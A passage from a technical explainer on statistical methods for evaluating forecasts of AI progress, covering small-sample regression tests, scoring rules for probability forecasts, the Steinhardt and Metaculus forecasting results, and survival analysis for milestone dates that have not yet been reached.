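A round with four benchmarks usually gives a much less precise slope than one with twelve. A standard t-test assumes equal precision, but Ibragimov and Müller's *t−statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference* shows that this assumption is unnecessary at the usual 5% level. Ibragimov and Müller rely on Bakirov and Székely's theorem that a two-sided t-test on independent, normally distributed estimates rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, even when the estimates differ in precision. When precision is very unequal, the test rejects less often. Their result also justifies the Fama-MacBeth method, which finance researchers had used for decades without any earlier formal justification that Ibragimov and Müller knew of.

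In their more general version, the evaluator divides the data into groups, estimates the slope in each group and runs a t-test on the estimates. The Fama-MacBeth method is the special case in which each group is one period. If neighbouring years are related, the evaluator could split 24 years of forecasts into eight groups of three years or, more cautiously, four groups of six.

Using fewer groups makes it harder to detect real effects. Compared with a test that used the true variance, the t-test's power is up to 32 percentage points lower with four groups, 13 with eight and 5.8 with sixteen. But a test with few groups tolerates some dependence between the groups' estimates. With four equally precise groups, the share of false rejections stays below 7.5% until the correlation between neighbouring estimates reaches about 0.18.

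Ibragimov and Müller also show that no procedure can safely use the data to choose the number of groups, so the evaluator has to justify the choice with knowledge of the subject. Dividing one survey of AI forecasts into coding, mathematics and computer use may not give three independent groups, because a single model release such as o3 could affect all three slopes. Separate years are safer, though not perfectly independent. Because every group counts equally, a round in which the forecasts hardly differ can produce a slope of −6 or 9 and dominate the result.

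In *Inference with Few Heterogeneous Clusters*, Ibragimov and Müller (2016) extend their earlier method to comparisons between two sets of groups. An evaluator could use this extension to compare a forecaster's slopes before and after a change in forecasting method, provided each period had a few rounds.

### Clustered standard errors and the wild bootstrap

Economists often prefer to fit one regression to all the data and adjust the standard error. Clustered standard errors allow targets in the same cluster, here a forecasting round, to have related errors. If x is a forecast's distance from the average forecast and e is the residual, the estimated variance of the slope is

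Σ over rounds (Σ within the round x × e)² / (Σ x²)².

Clustering adds the values of x × e within a round before squaring. Suppose a round has three targets for which x × e is 3, 2 and 4. Treating them as independent would contribute 9 + 4 + 16 = 29 to the numerator. Clustering contributes (3 + 2 + 4)² = 81, because errors in the same direction reinforce each other.

The formula needs many clusters. With only three rounds, it estimates a variance from three squared numbers, which tend to be too small because the regression line was fitted to the same data. Many evaluators also use the large-sample critical value of 1.96, which ignores the uncertainty in the standard error. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, warn that standard tests can reject true hypotheses too often with five to thirty clusters. They found rejection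 rates of 10% in tests intended to have a rate of 5%.

The problem can be worse when clusters differ. Ibragimov and Müller simulated data with 10 clusters of 50 observations and tested a true hypothesis at the 5% level. Depending on how the errors behaved, tests with clustered standard errors rejected it between 4.9% and 14.7% of the time, even with a critical value adjusted for the small number of clusters. Their t-test on group estimates rejected it between 3.8% and 5.3% of the time.

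Cameron and colleagues could bring the rejection rate back to 5% with bootstrap methods, of which the wild cluster bootstrap is now the best known. To test whether the slope is 0, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Fit the regression with the slope fixed at 0 and calculate the residuals.
2. Toss a coin for each round. On heads keep all of that round's residuals, and on tails reverse all their signs.
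3. Add the residuals to the fitted values to make artificial outcomes, run the usual regression on them and record the t-statistic.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses, and count how often the artificial t-statistic is at least as far from 0 as the real one.

Reversing a whole round at once preserves the relationships between its targets. The method assumes that the rounds are independent and that an error of a given size is about equally likely in either direction.

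Three rounds have only 2³ = 8 patterns of signs. Reversing every sign produces a t-statistic of the same size as the real one, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8 = 0.25. This minimum falls to 0.063 with five rounds and 0.031 with six. An annual survey that began with 2025 would therefore have to run until the end of 2030 before this test could give a significant result. Drawing the multipliers from more than two values gives more patterns but doesn't add evidence. The method can also go badly wrong when one or two rounds supply nearly all the variation in forecasts.

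### Forecasts whose periods overlap

Surveying a panel more often adds little independent evidence when the forecast periods overlap heavily. A panel that makes a year-ahead forecast every month has 24 forecasts after two years, and each successive pair shares eleven of its twelve months. If monthly surprises are independent and equally large, errors one month apart have a correlation of 11/12, and errors six months apart have a correlation of 1/2. The average of the 24 errors is then only as precise as the average of about 2.4 independent ones.

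Lars Hansen and Robert Hodrick worked on this problem in 1980 to test whether forward exchange rates predict later exchange rates. They used the fact that a good forecaster's errors should be unrelated once the forecast periods no longer overlap. For year-ahead forecasts made monthly, the corrected variance of the average error is

(1/n) × [γ₀ + 2 × (γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ₁₁)],

where n is the number of forecasts, γ₀ is the variance of the errors and γₖ is the covariance between errors k months apart. For the slope, the evaluator applies the same correction to the products of error and forecast.

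Estimates of these covariances are noisy, and the total can even be negative, which is impossible for a variance. Newey and West solved this in 1987 by giving less weight to covariances between errors further apart. With eleven lags, the weights fall from 11/12 for γ₁ to 1/12 for γ₁₁. The estimate can't be negative, but it is too small. With the correlations above, the brackets should contain 12 times γ₀, but the Newey-West weights give about 8 times γ₀ even with unlimited data, which makes the standard error 18% too small. Including more lags reduces this bias but requires a longer record.

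Corrections for related outcomes can fail when the record is short. Ibragimov and Müller simulated 25 periods of data on 50 units and applied the Newey-West correction to Fama-MacBeth slopes. In one set of simulations, the corrected test was meant to reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time, but it rejected 12.6% of the time when the periods were unrelated and 34.8% when they were strongly related. A t-test on four blocks of consecutive periods rejected 4.9% and 9.8% of the time, respectively. For a short AI survey, a t-test on a few long blocks is therefore safer than a correction designed for long series.

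Overlap also affects the Diebold-Mariano test, which compares the errors of two forecasters. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a small-sample version in 1997. For n forecasts made h periods ahead, the evaluator multiplies the test statistic by

√{[n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n] / n}

and compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For 24 monthly forecasts made twelve months ahead, the multiplier is 0.52, so an apparently significant statistic of 2.5 becomes an unremarkable 1.3. When forecasts don't overlap, h is 1 and the correction only replaces n with n − 1 in the standard deviation. The earlier comparison of the survey medians with the no-change rule already included this.

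### Panels of forecasters

Evaluators usually see only a survey's average or median forecast, but they can answer more questions with individual forecasts. In 1990, Michael Keane and David Runkle tested whether professional forecasters' predictions of US inflation were rational, using each forecaster's individual answers. Their test allowed the forecasters' errors to be correlated, because an oil shock surprises everybody at once.

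Testing each person's forecasts separately also avoids a problem with averages. Suppose two independent pieces of news will determine how far a benchmark score rises, and Ana has heard one and Ben the other. If both forecast as well as they can, each has a slope of 1. Their average reflects only half of each piece of news, so outcomes vary twice as much as the average forecasts and the slope is 2. Averaging removes personal noise, which brings the slope closer to 1, but it also dilutes private information, which pushes the slope above 1. A survey median may therefore have a slope above 1 even if no respondent was too cautious.

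Antony Davies and Kajal Lahiri extended the approach in 1995 to panels in which many people forecast the same outcomes from several different dates. Their model divides each error into three parts:

error = person's bias + common surprise + person's remaining error.

The common surprise includes everything unexpected that happened between the forecast and the outcome, so it is the same for everyone who forecast the target on the same date. If a panel forecasts December's best FrontierMath score in January and again in July, the two common surprises differ by the news that arrived from January to July. Both include the news from July to December, which the model counts only once.

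This model could separate people who always underestimate progress from people who were surprised by one fast year. It needs each person's answers over several years, because a bias shared by the whole panel looks the same as a shared surprise until the panel has also forecast some slow years. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel would suit the method if the Forecasting Research Institute released answers linked by respondent across surveys.

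### Simulating a forecaster without skill

Each formula so far deals with one or two complications. A real evaluation may have common shocks, ceilings, outcomes that were revised and several scales, all in one small data set. Simulation can include all of them:

1. Keep the real starting scores, dates and number of targets.
2. Generate artificial outcomes with a plausible amount of variation and plausible correlations between benchmarks.
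3. Generate forecasts from someone who knows only the starting scores and the general pace of progress.
4. Run the entire evaluation on the artificial data, including any choice of scale or removal of outliers.
5. Repeat this thousands of times and see how often the unskilled forecaster does as well as the real one.

The 24 random assignments of forecast gains were a very small version of this, with the real outcomes kept fixed.

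In simple cases we can calculate what such a simulation would find. For example, if there is no true bias and the errors are independent and normally distributed, a t-test on four targets rejects the hypothesis of no bias 5% of the time. The rate rises to 11% if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, 25% at 0.5, and 50% at 0.8. At a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator has to raise the critical value from 3.2 to 7.1 to bring the rate back to 5%.

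The weakness is that the evaluator has to assume the correlations, so they should publish the code and results for several values. They should also state the simple rule that the simulated forecaster follows, since that rule defines "without skill".

### Pooling slopes with a hierarchical model

A hierarchical model is a compromise between treating the rounds as unrelated and assuming they all have the same slope. It assumes that each round's true slope comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that the estimated slope equals the true slope plus sampling error. The model then pulls each estimate towards the mean, with a stronger pull on less precise estimates.

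If the earlier slopes of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1 each have a standard error of 0.3, sampling error should account for 0.3² = 0.09 of their variance of 0.13. That leaves 0.04 for real differences between rounds, so τ is about 0.2. Pooling leaves each slope at 0.04 / 0.13, or 31%, of its original distance from the average of 0.8. The pooled slopes are 0.68, 0.83 and 0.89, so the model attributes most of the apparent difference between rounds to sampling error.

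Three rounds provide very little information about τ, however. All three pooled slopes would be 0.8 if τ were 0, but 0.43, 0.89 and 1.08, almost the original estimates, if it were 1. A Bayesian analysis handles this uncertainty with priors, which are distributions over the values of μ and τ that the evaluator considered plausible before seeing the data.

The prior matters most when there is only one round. In raw scores, the 2025 survey gave a slope of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.41. An evaluator who trusts forecasters might start with a prior centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and get a combined estimate of 0.93. A sceptic whose prior has the same width but is centred on 0 would get 0.28. Both calculations treat the standard error as exact, which makes four benchmarks look more informative than they are. Readers need to see the prior to interpret either estimate, so the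 evaluator should report results for at least one trusting and one sceptical prior. If the conclusions still differ, there isn't enough evidence to settle the question.

### Allowing for several scales

Someone who runs five independent tests at the 5% level has a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Applying five scales to the survey, as was done earlier, also gives five chances of a false positive, although these tests aren't independent because they use the same forecasts and outcomes.

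The highest correlation on any of the scales was 0.92, for changes in points measured from the starting scores after o3. On its own, it has a one-sided permutation p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. The Bonferroni correction multiplies a p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.42. The correction guards against false positives but is too strict for tests that overlap so much.

A permutation test can account for the overlap. For each of the 24 pairings, the evaluator reassigns each benchmark's outcomes on all five scales together, calculates the five correlations and keeps the highest. Six pairings, including the real one, reach 0.92 on at least one scale, so the corrected p-value is 0.25. Even that is generous to the respondents, because much of the agreement on this scale came from changing two of the starting scores.

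The same correction applies to choices that are easier to overlook, such as which outcome to use after a revision or whether to leave out FrontierMath. Choosing one main analysis in advance makes most of this correction unnecessary.

An evaluator can also combine related questions in a single test. Fosten and colleagues do this for forecasts at several horizons and for several economic series. They obtain critical values by resampling blocks of consecutive periods, which keeps related errors together. In one application, forecasts of four US series failed the joint test, and a closer look found the problem only in the inflation-type series, not in industrial production or employment. With a long enough record, an evaluator could test forecasts of AI benchmarks and revenue together, and examine them separately only if they fail the joint test.

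The minimum in this table is the least data each method needs to give a usable answer at the 5% level, not the amount needed for good power.

| Method | Minimum data | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | One round with 4 targets (one-sided) or 5 (two-sided) | Some targets are more closely related than others, or have different starting scores |
| Fama-MacBeth | 2 rounds, though 4 or more are much better | Shocks that last from one round to the next |
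| T-test on group estimates | 2 groups, though 8 or more are much better | Groups that share shocks |
| Clustered standard errors | More than about 30 rounds | Too many false positives with few rounds |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 6 rounds | One or two rounds supply most of the variation in forecasts |
| Hansen-Hodrick and Newey-West corrections | A record many times longer than the forecast horizon | Standard errors that are too small in short records |
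| Forecaster panel | Individual forecasts for several target dates | Mistaking a shared surprise for a shared bias |
| Simulation under no skill | One round | Wrong assumptions about correlations |
| Hierarchical model | One round with a strong prior, or several rounds | The prior decides the answer |

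## Evaluating forecasts stated as probabilities

A scoring rule measures the gap between a probability forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Evaluators can average these scores over many events. But forecasters can get a good average merely by avoiding overconfidence, and forecasts are informative only if they distinguish likelier events from less likely ones.

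### Three scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was a 60% chance that OpenAI's cybersecurity risk rating would rise. It did rise, so the forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Someone who says 50% about everything always scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, here −ln 0.6 = 0.51. Some websites leave out the minus sign, so that higher scores are better. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score does. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning the Olympiad gold medal that it later won, and experts gave it 8.6%. Their Brier scores are close, at 0.95 and 0.84, but their logarithmic scores are further apart, at 3.77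 and 2.45. A forecast of 0% would have had a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is for forecasts that give a whole distribution of possible values. If F(x) is the stated probability that the outcome will be at most x, and y is the outcome,

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx,

where 1(x ≥ y) is 1 if x is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "Will the outcome be at most x?" Suppose a forecaster thinks a benchmark score is equally likely to end up anywhere from 40 to 80, and it ends up at 50. The integral is 0.21 from 40 to 50 and 5.63 from 50 to 80, so the CRPS is about 5.83 points. Spreading the probability evenly from 0 to 100 would have scored 8.33. For a single number the CRPS is just the size of the error, so a flat prediction of 60 would have scored 10.

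Under all three rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If someone believes the probability is q but states p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the best choice is p = q. The same is true for the CRPS, because it is a sum of Brier scores. The expected logarithmic score, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is lowest when q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which again means p = q. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property proper. The absolute error isn't a proper score for probabilities, because a forecaster who believes 70% expects an error of 0.42 after saying 70%, but only 0.30 after saying 100%.

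A prize for the best score can encourage forecasters to state probabilities they don't believe. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found that superforecasters became slightly more biased than ordinary teams in the last ten days or so before a question resolved, because their probabilities of change were too low. They suspect that some superforecasters were trying to come first. Someone who believes 5% but says 0.5% improves their Brier score from 0.0025 to 0.000025 if the event doesn't happen, but worsens it from 0.90 to 0.99 if it does. This makes their expected score worse but may increase their chance of winning.

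### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In an invented example, a forecaster gives probabilities for 20 AI milestones and uses only two numbers.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 60% |

The Brier scores add up to 5.0, so the average is 0.25, the same as the forecaster would have scored by saying 50% every time. Yet the events the forecaster gave a 90% chance happened three times as often as those given a 10% chance.

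The meteorologist Murphy showed how to separate these two facts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). The evaluator groups the forecasts by stated probability. If group k has nₖ of the N forecasts, a stated probability of pₖ and an observed frequency of oₖ, and the overall frequency is o, then

Brier score = Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² / N − Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² / N + o(1 − o).

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, so lower is better, despite the name. Here it is half of 0.1² plus half of 0.3², or 0.05. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency of 40%, which is 0.2² = 0.04 for both groups. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the score of someone who always states the overall frequency. The Brier score is therefore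 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.25.

Resolution is the part that measures informativeness. Anyone who says 50% every time has a resolution of 0 and a score of 0.25, made up of 0.24 for uncertainty and 0.01 for reliability. A reader who knew the invented forecaster's habits could replace 10% with 20% and 90% with 60%, which would remove the reliability term and lower the score to 0.20. The invented forecaster's ratio of resolution to uncertainty, the counterpart of R-squared, is 0.17. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition to every proper score and proves that better-informed forecasts have better resolution.

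With few forecasts, resolution can appear by chance. If the forecasts contain no information, expected resolution is roughly the number of groups minus one, times uncertainty, divided by the number of forecasts. In the example, this is 0.012 for two groups but 0.108 for ten groups of two. If every forecast had its own group, resolution would equal uncertainty, as if the forecaster had known every outcome. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* mentions the need to round forecasts into groups and the bias in the estimates. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* notes that the sample figures also exaggerate how much recalibration could help. The invented forecaster's resolution of 0.04 may itself be luck, since randomly shuffling the 20 outcomes would produce a gap between the groups at least this large, in the right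 direction, about 8% of the time.

### The calibration regression

A regression avoids the grouping. The statistician David Cox proposed it in 1958, and it is the counterpart of the forecast regression for events:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the stated probability.

The evaluator fits a and b by logistic regression, which chooses the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. Well-calibrated forecasts give a = 0 and b = 1. If a is 0, a slope b between 0 and 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%. If b is 0, the stated probabilities don't help predict which events happen.

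In the example, the forecasts of 10% and 90% have log-odds of −2.20 and 2.20, while the observed frequencies of 20% and 60% have log-odds of −1.39 and 0.41. The slope is (0.41 + 1.39) / 4.39 = 0.41, and the intercept is −0.49. The fitted line would adjust a 99% forecast from this forecaster to about 80%. The approximate 95% interval for the slope, −0.05 to 0.86, excludes 1 but includes 0, so these 20 forecasts are better evidence that the forecaster was overconfident than that the forecasts were informative.

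Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, fitted a regression of this kind to 23 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI that Metaculus asked in late 2019 and early 2020. The forecasters were top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. His result corresponds to a slope of about 2.1, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 6.9. With a slope of 2.1 and no intercept, events the group gave a 70% chance would have happened about 85% of the time. He calls the result very weak evidence of underconfidence.

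Noise lowers the slope, as in an ordinary forecast regression, and averaging people's forecasts can push it above 1. Metaculus publishes two combined forecasts. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction also gives more weight to forecasters with good track records and moves the result away from 50%.

### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues wanted to know why some forecasters in IARPA's 2011–2015 geopolitical tournament did better than others. In their model, all the evidence for and against an event adds up to a hidden number Z*, and the event happens if Z* is positive. A forecaster forms an impression Z of that number. Then

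- bias = average of Z − average of Z*
- information = cov(Z, Z*)
- noise = var(Z) − cov(Z, Z*).

Z* has a variance of 1, so information ranges from 0 to 1.

Two tosses of a fair coin illustrate the difference between information, bias and noise. Suppose a forecaster has to give the probability of two heads. Someone who knows nothing should say 25%. Someone who sees the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and these forecasts vary only because the forecaster has information about the outcome. A biased forecaster who also sees the first toss, but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, would say 60% or 0%, which is too high on average. A noisy forecaster sees the first toss and an unrelated one, mistakes the unrelated one for the second toss, and says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise.

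The noisy forecaster has the same information as the person who sees only the first toss, but has a Brier score of 0.25 instead of 0.125. Saying 25% every time would score 0.1875, so here the noise does more harm than the information does good. Noise also reduces resolution, from 0.0625 to about 0.021, because a reader can't tell which forecasts to trust. A forecaster with low resolution may therefore have known little, or have known more but been erratic.

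To separate these cases, the model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Forecasters who were aware of these errors would correct for them, and a noisy forecaster would then look like a cautious one with less information.

The data came from the Good Judgment Project, whose organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability or to teams. Each year they also put the best 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, into elite teams. Satopää and colleagues used forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved, and recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. The last three columns split the improvement into three parts, each given as a percentage of the first group's expected Brier score.

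| Comparison | Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.21, 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.19, 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19, 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Noise reduction accounted for the largest part of the gain in accuracy in every case, even for training that the organisers had designed to reduce bias. Superforecasters had nearly twice as much information as untrained individuals (0.60 against 0.32) and almost three quarters less noise (0.28 against 1.02). Satopää and colleagues conclude that discipline may matter more than unusually clever readings of the news.

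The order of the shares is more certain than their exact sizes. The percentages imply that the model predicts a score of about 0.25 for untrained individuals in the last row, well above their actual 0.19, and its noise term may include the effects of anything else the model describes badly. The model also treats events as independent. This was a fair approximation for questions ranging from Syria to bond yields, where forecasts of different events had an average correlation of 0.12. AI benchmarks tend to rise together, so the approximation would be poor for them.

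The finding helps explain why survey medians beat most individuals. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues later found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts of the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. About 60 to 70 people gave probability distributions through the forecasting platform Hypermind. Besides MATH and MMLU, the benchmarks were Something Something v2, which tests video recognition, and a version of the image-recognition test CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the system.

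| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Altered CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |

If the 90% intervals were correct and the outcomes independent, two or more of the four outcomes would fall outside their intervals about 5% of the time. The probability is higher if the outcomes are related, as those for MATH and MMLU may be, since both measure language models. The 50.3% result on MATH came out on 30 June, the last day that counted. If it had come out a day later, the best result would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

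Hypermind's software limited how wide some distributions could be, and the prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question, but neither fully explains the miss on MATH. Steinhardt paid a separate group, Samotsvety Forecasting, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score, and the 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of their distribution.

For the second year, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022 and reported the results in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The best scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information, yet the MMLU outcome fell far outside their distribution. They did well on MATH, where their distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's and still included the outcome.

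Two outcomes can't establish that Steinhardt and Metaculus are well calibrated, as he describes them, because two percentiles drawn at random would both fall between the 25th and the 75th a quarter of the time. His written reasons add some evidence. He had expected gains on MATH from larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and he thinks both contributed, but he forgot that new models would also train on more data.

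### Did Metaculus beat chance on AI?

In March 2023, Vasco Grilo reported in *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* that the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on questions in the artificial intelligence category. He called this close to random, since always saying 50% scores 0.25. About 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions in his AI sample had resolved as "yes", and always saying 36.5% would have scored 0.232.

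Metaculus replied that this category included only some of its AI questions, and published results for all that had resolved:

| | Questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Uninformed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 64 | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| Numerical questions (CRPS) | 88 | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The uninformed forecast is 50% for a yes-or-no question and an even spread of probability over the allowed range for a numerical one. The Community Prediction has a skill score against this baseline of 0.17 on yes-or-no questions and 0.44 on numerical ones. Metaculus calculated that luck would produce the numerical result less than 0.1% of the time. But an even spread ignores the starting value and any trend, so it is much easier to beat than the simple rules in an earlier section.

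Metaculus argued that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can score badly on yes-or-no questions. Such a forecaster's expected score on an event with probability p is p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 when p is between about 29% and 71%. In Metaculus's simulations, a perfectly calibrated Community Prediction would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus concluded that nobody could call the forecasts "near chance" without first rejecting the hypothesis that they were calibrated.

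Forecasts can be reliable without having any resolution. Someone who always states the overall frequency is perfectly calibrated but tells readers nothing about which events will happen. A better test than calibration alone is to compare the forecasts' Brier score with the score expected from forecasts that contain no information. Suppose the stated probabilities were typically 20 points away from 50% and the outcomes were coin flips. The expected score would be 0.25 + 0.2² = 0.29, with a standard error of 0.025 for 64 independent questions, so a score of 0.207 would be more than three standard errors better. If the questions were correlated and gave only as much evidence as 16 independent ones, it would be 1.7 standard errors better.

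The comparison also depends on when the evaluator takes the forecasts. These scores average over the whole time a question is open, including the last weeks, when the answer may be nearly obvious. *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) also scored the forecasts a tenth of the way through the time each question was open. At that point, the Community Prediction scored 0.226 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182. A rule based on how often earlier questions in the same categories had resolved "yes" scored 0.248, on a slightly smaller set of questions. On the 13 AI questions that were open at least a year before resolution, the Community Prediction scored 0.254 a year ahead and the Metaculus Prediction 0.107.

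The Metaculus Prediction therefore contained useful information early on, but the evidence that the Community Prediction did too is weak. Both did much better on Metaculus questions in general, where the Community Prediction's average score was 0.127. AI questions may be harder, or the crowd may know less about AI, and the scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

### Errors that cancel across categories

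Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned the AI Progress Tournament from Metaculus in 2019. Its 111 questions covered benchmarks, computing hardware, numbers of research papers and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously.

Prieto calculated where each outcome fell in the forecast distribution, as a percentile. If the forecasts were calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and across all the questions he couldn't reject an even spread. But forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain that. The gap between benchmarks and each of the other categories was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

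About 70% of the forecasts beat one that spread probability evenly over the allowed range. On a logarithmic scale where higher is better and an even spread scores 0, the forecasts averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. When forecasters overestimated, they often missed badly, with the outcome more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th.

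One reading is that AI improved faster on tests than in its wider effects. Prieto doubts this because the hardware questions included supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months depends on conference deadlines. The pattern also did not hold for everything in the 2025 survey, whose respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue and two of the four percentage benchmarks by a wide margin.

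A regression that pools forecasts across categories can be useless if the forecasts are too low in one category and too high in another. For example, with all targets on a common scale of growth, forecasters might order the targets within each category perfectly but be 20 points too low on benchmarks and 20 points too high on papers.

| | Forecasts | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Three benchmarks | 10, 20, 30 | 30, 40, 50 |
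| Three counts of papers | 30, 40, 50 | 10, 20, 30 |

Within each category the slope is 1 and R-squared is 1. Over all six targets the bias is 0, the slope is −0.2 and R-squared is 0.04, so the forecasts look unbiased and worthless. The pooled slope is a weighted average,

pooled slope = w × slope within categories + (1 − w) × slope between category averages,

where w is the share of the forecasts' variance that lies within categories. Here w is 0.4 and the slope between the averages is −1, which gives 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

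The effect can also go the other way. Forecasters might have expected the benchmarks to grow more than the papers, with forecasts of 30, 40 and 50 for benchmarks and 10, 20 and 30 for papers. The same 20-point errors would then give a slope of 2.2 and an R-squared of 0.83, and the forecasters would look well informed but far too cautious. If the categories had the same average forecast, the slope would stay at 1 and only R-squared would fall.

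Giving each category its own intercept recovers the slope of 1 in all these cases. The evaluator should also publish the intercepts, because readers of the next benchmark forecast need to know that previous benchmark forecasts were too low.

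## Evaluating forecasts of dates, including dates not yet reached

If someone predicts that AI will pass a milestone in 2030, we can't know how many years off the forecast was until AI passes the milestone. Evaluators who compare predicted dates with actual ones are therefore tempted to leave out milestones that AI hasn't reached, which makes even good forecasters look as if they underestimated the pace of progress.

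### Why only early arrivals get counted

In this invented example, a forecaster predicts how many years AI will take to reach each of six milestones. An evaluator checks the forecasts after five years.

| Milestone | Forecast | Actual | Known after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 6 | more than 5 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 9 | more than 5 |
| E | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 8 | 11 | more than 5 |

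When all six actual dates are known, the forecasts show no bias and the forecast regression has a slope of 1. But after five years, the evaluator knows the actual dates only for A, C and E. These took 3.3 years on average, compared with an average forecast of 6, so the forecasts look 2.7 years too late. The slope calculated from these three dates is 0.75.

The forecaster expected E and F in year 8, so they could enter the sample only by arriving at least three years early. The evaluator also ignores evidence about B, which was due in year 4 and still hasn't arrived, so its forecast was at least a year too early. Waiting helps only slowly. After ten years only F would be missing, but the forecasts would still look 0.6 years too late.

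Selecting milestones by their forecast dates avoids this problem. If the forecasts are medians, then on average at least half of the milestones whose forecast dates have passed should have been reached. In this example, only A and B have forecast dates that have passed, and one of them has been reached. This check is fair, but it ignores the other four milestones.

### Treating the rest as censored

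Medical researchers have the same difficulty when patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use survival analysis, which treats these cases as censored outcomes. The likelihood measures how well a forecast fits the data. A milestone that AI has reached contributes to the likelihood the probability density that the forecast gave to its actual date, and one that AI hasn't reached contributes the probability that the forecast gave to dates after the evaluation.

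A simple version assumes that each waiting time has an exponential distribution with an average of k times the forecast. If k is 1, the forecasts are right on average, and if k is above 1, milestones take longer than forecast. The best estimate is

k = Σ(years waited so far / forecast) / number of milestones reached.

For B, D and F, we use the 5 years waited so far. The six ratios add up to 4.33, so k is 4.33 / 3 = 1.44. Averaging only the ratios for A, C and E would give 0.54, which would wrongly suggest that milestones arrive in about half the forecast time. With all six actual dates, k is exactly 1, so the censored estimate is too high. But its 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 6, which correctly reflects how uncertain an estimate based on only three arrivals is.

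The exponential distribution assumes that a milestone that hasn't arrived yet is equally likely to arrive in any year, which is doubtful for AI because progress accumulates. The Kaplan-Meier method doesn't assume this. Starting from 1, the evaluator goes through the ratios from smallest to largest and, at each one where milestones arrived, multiplies the running result by the share of remaining milestones that didn't arrive. Two of the six arrived at a ratio of 0.5, which leaves 4/6. One of the remaining four arrived at 0.625, which leaves 4/6 × 3/4 = 1/2. No others arrived, so the estimate is that half the milestones arrive before their forecast dates and half after, as they should if the forecasts are good medians.

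With more data, the evaluator can use the same kind of likelihood to regress the logarithm of the actual waiting time on the logarithm of the forecast. This gives an intercept and a slope, as in an ordinary forecast regression.

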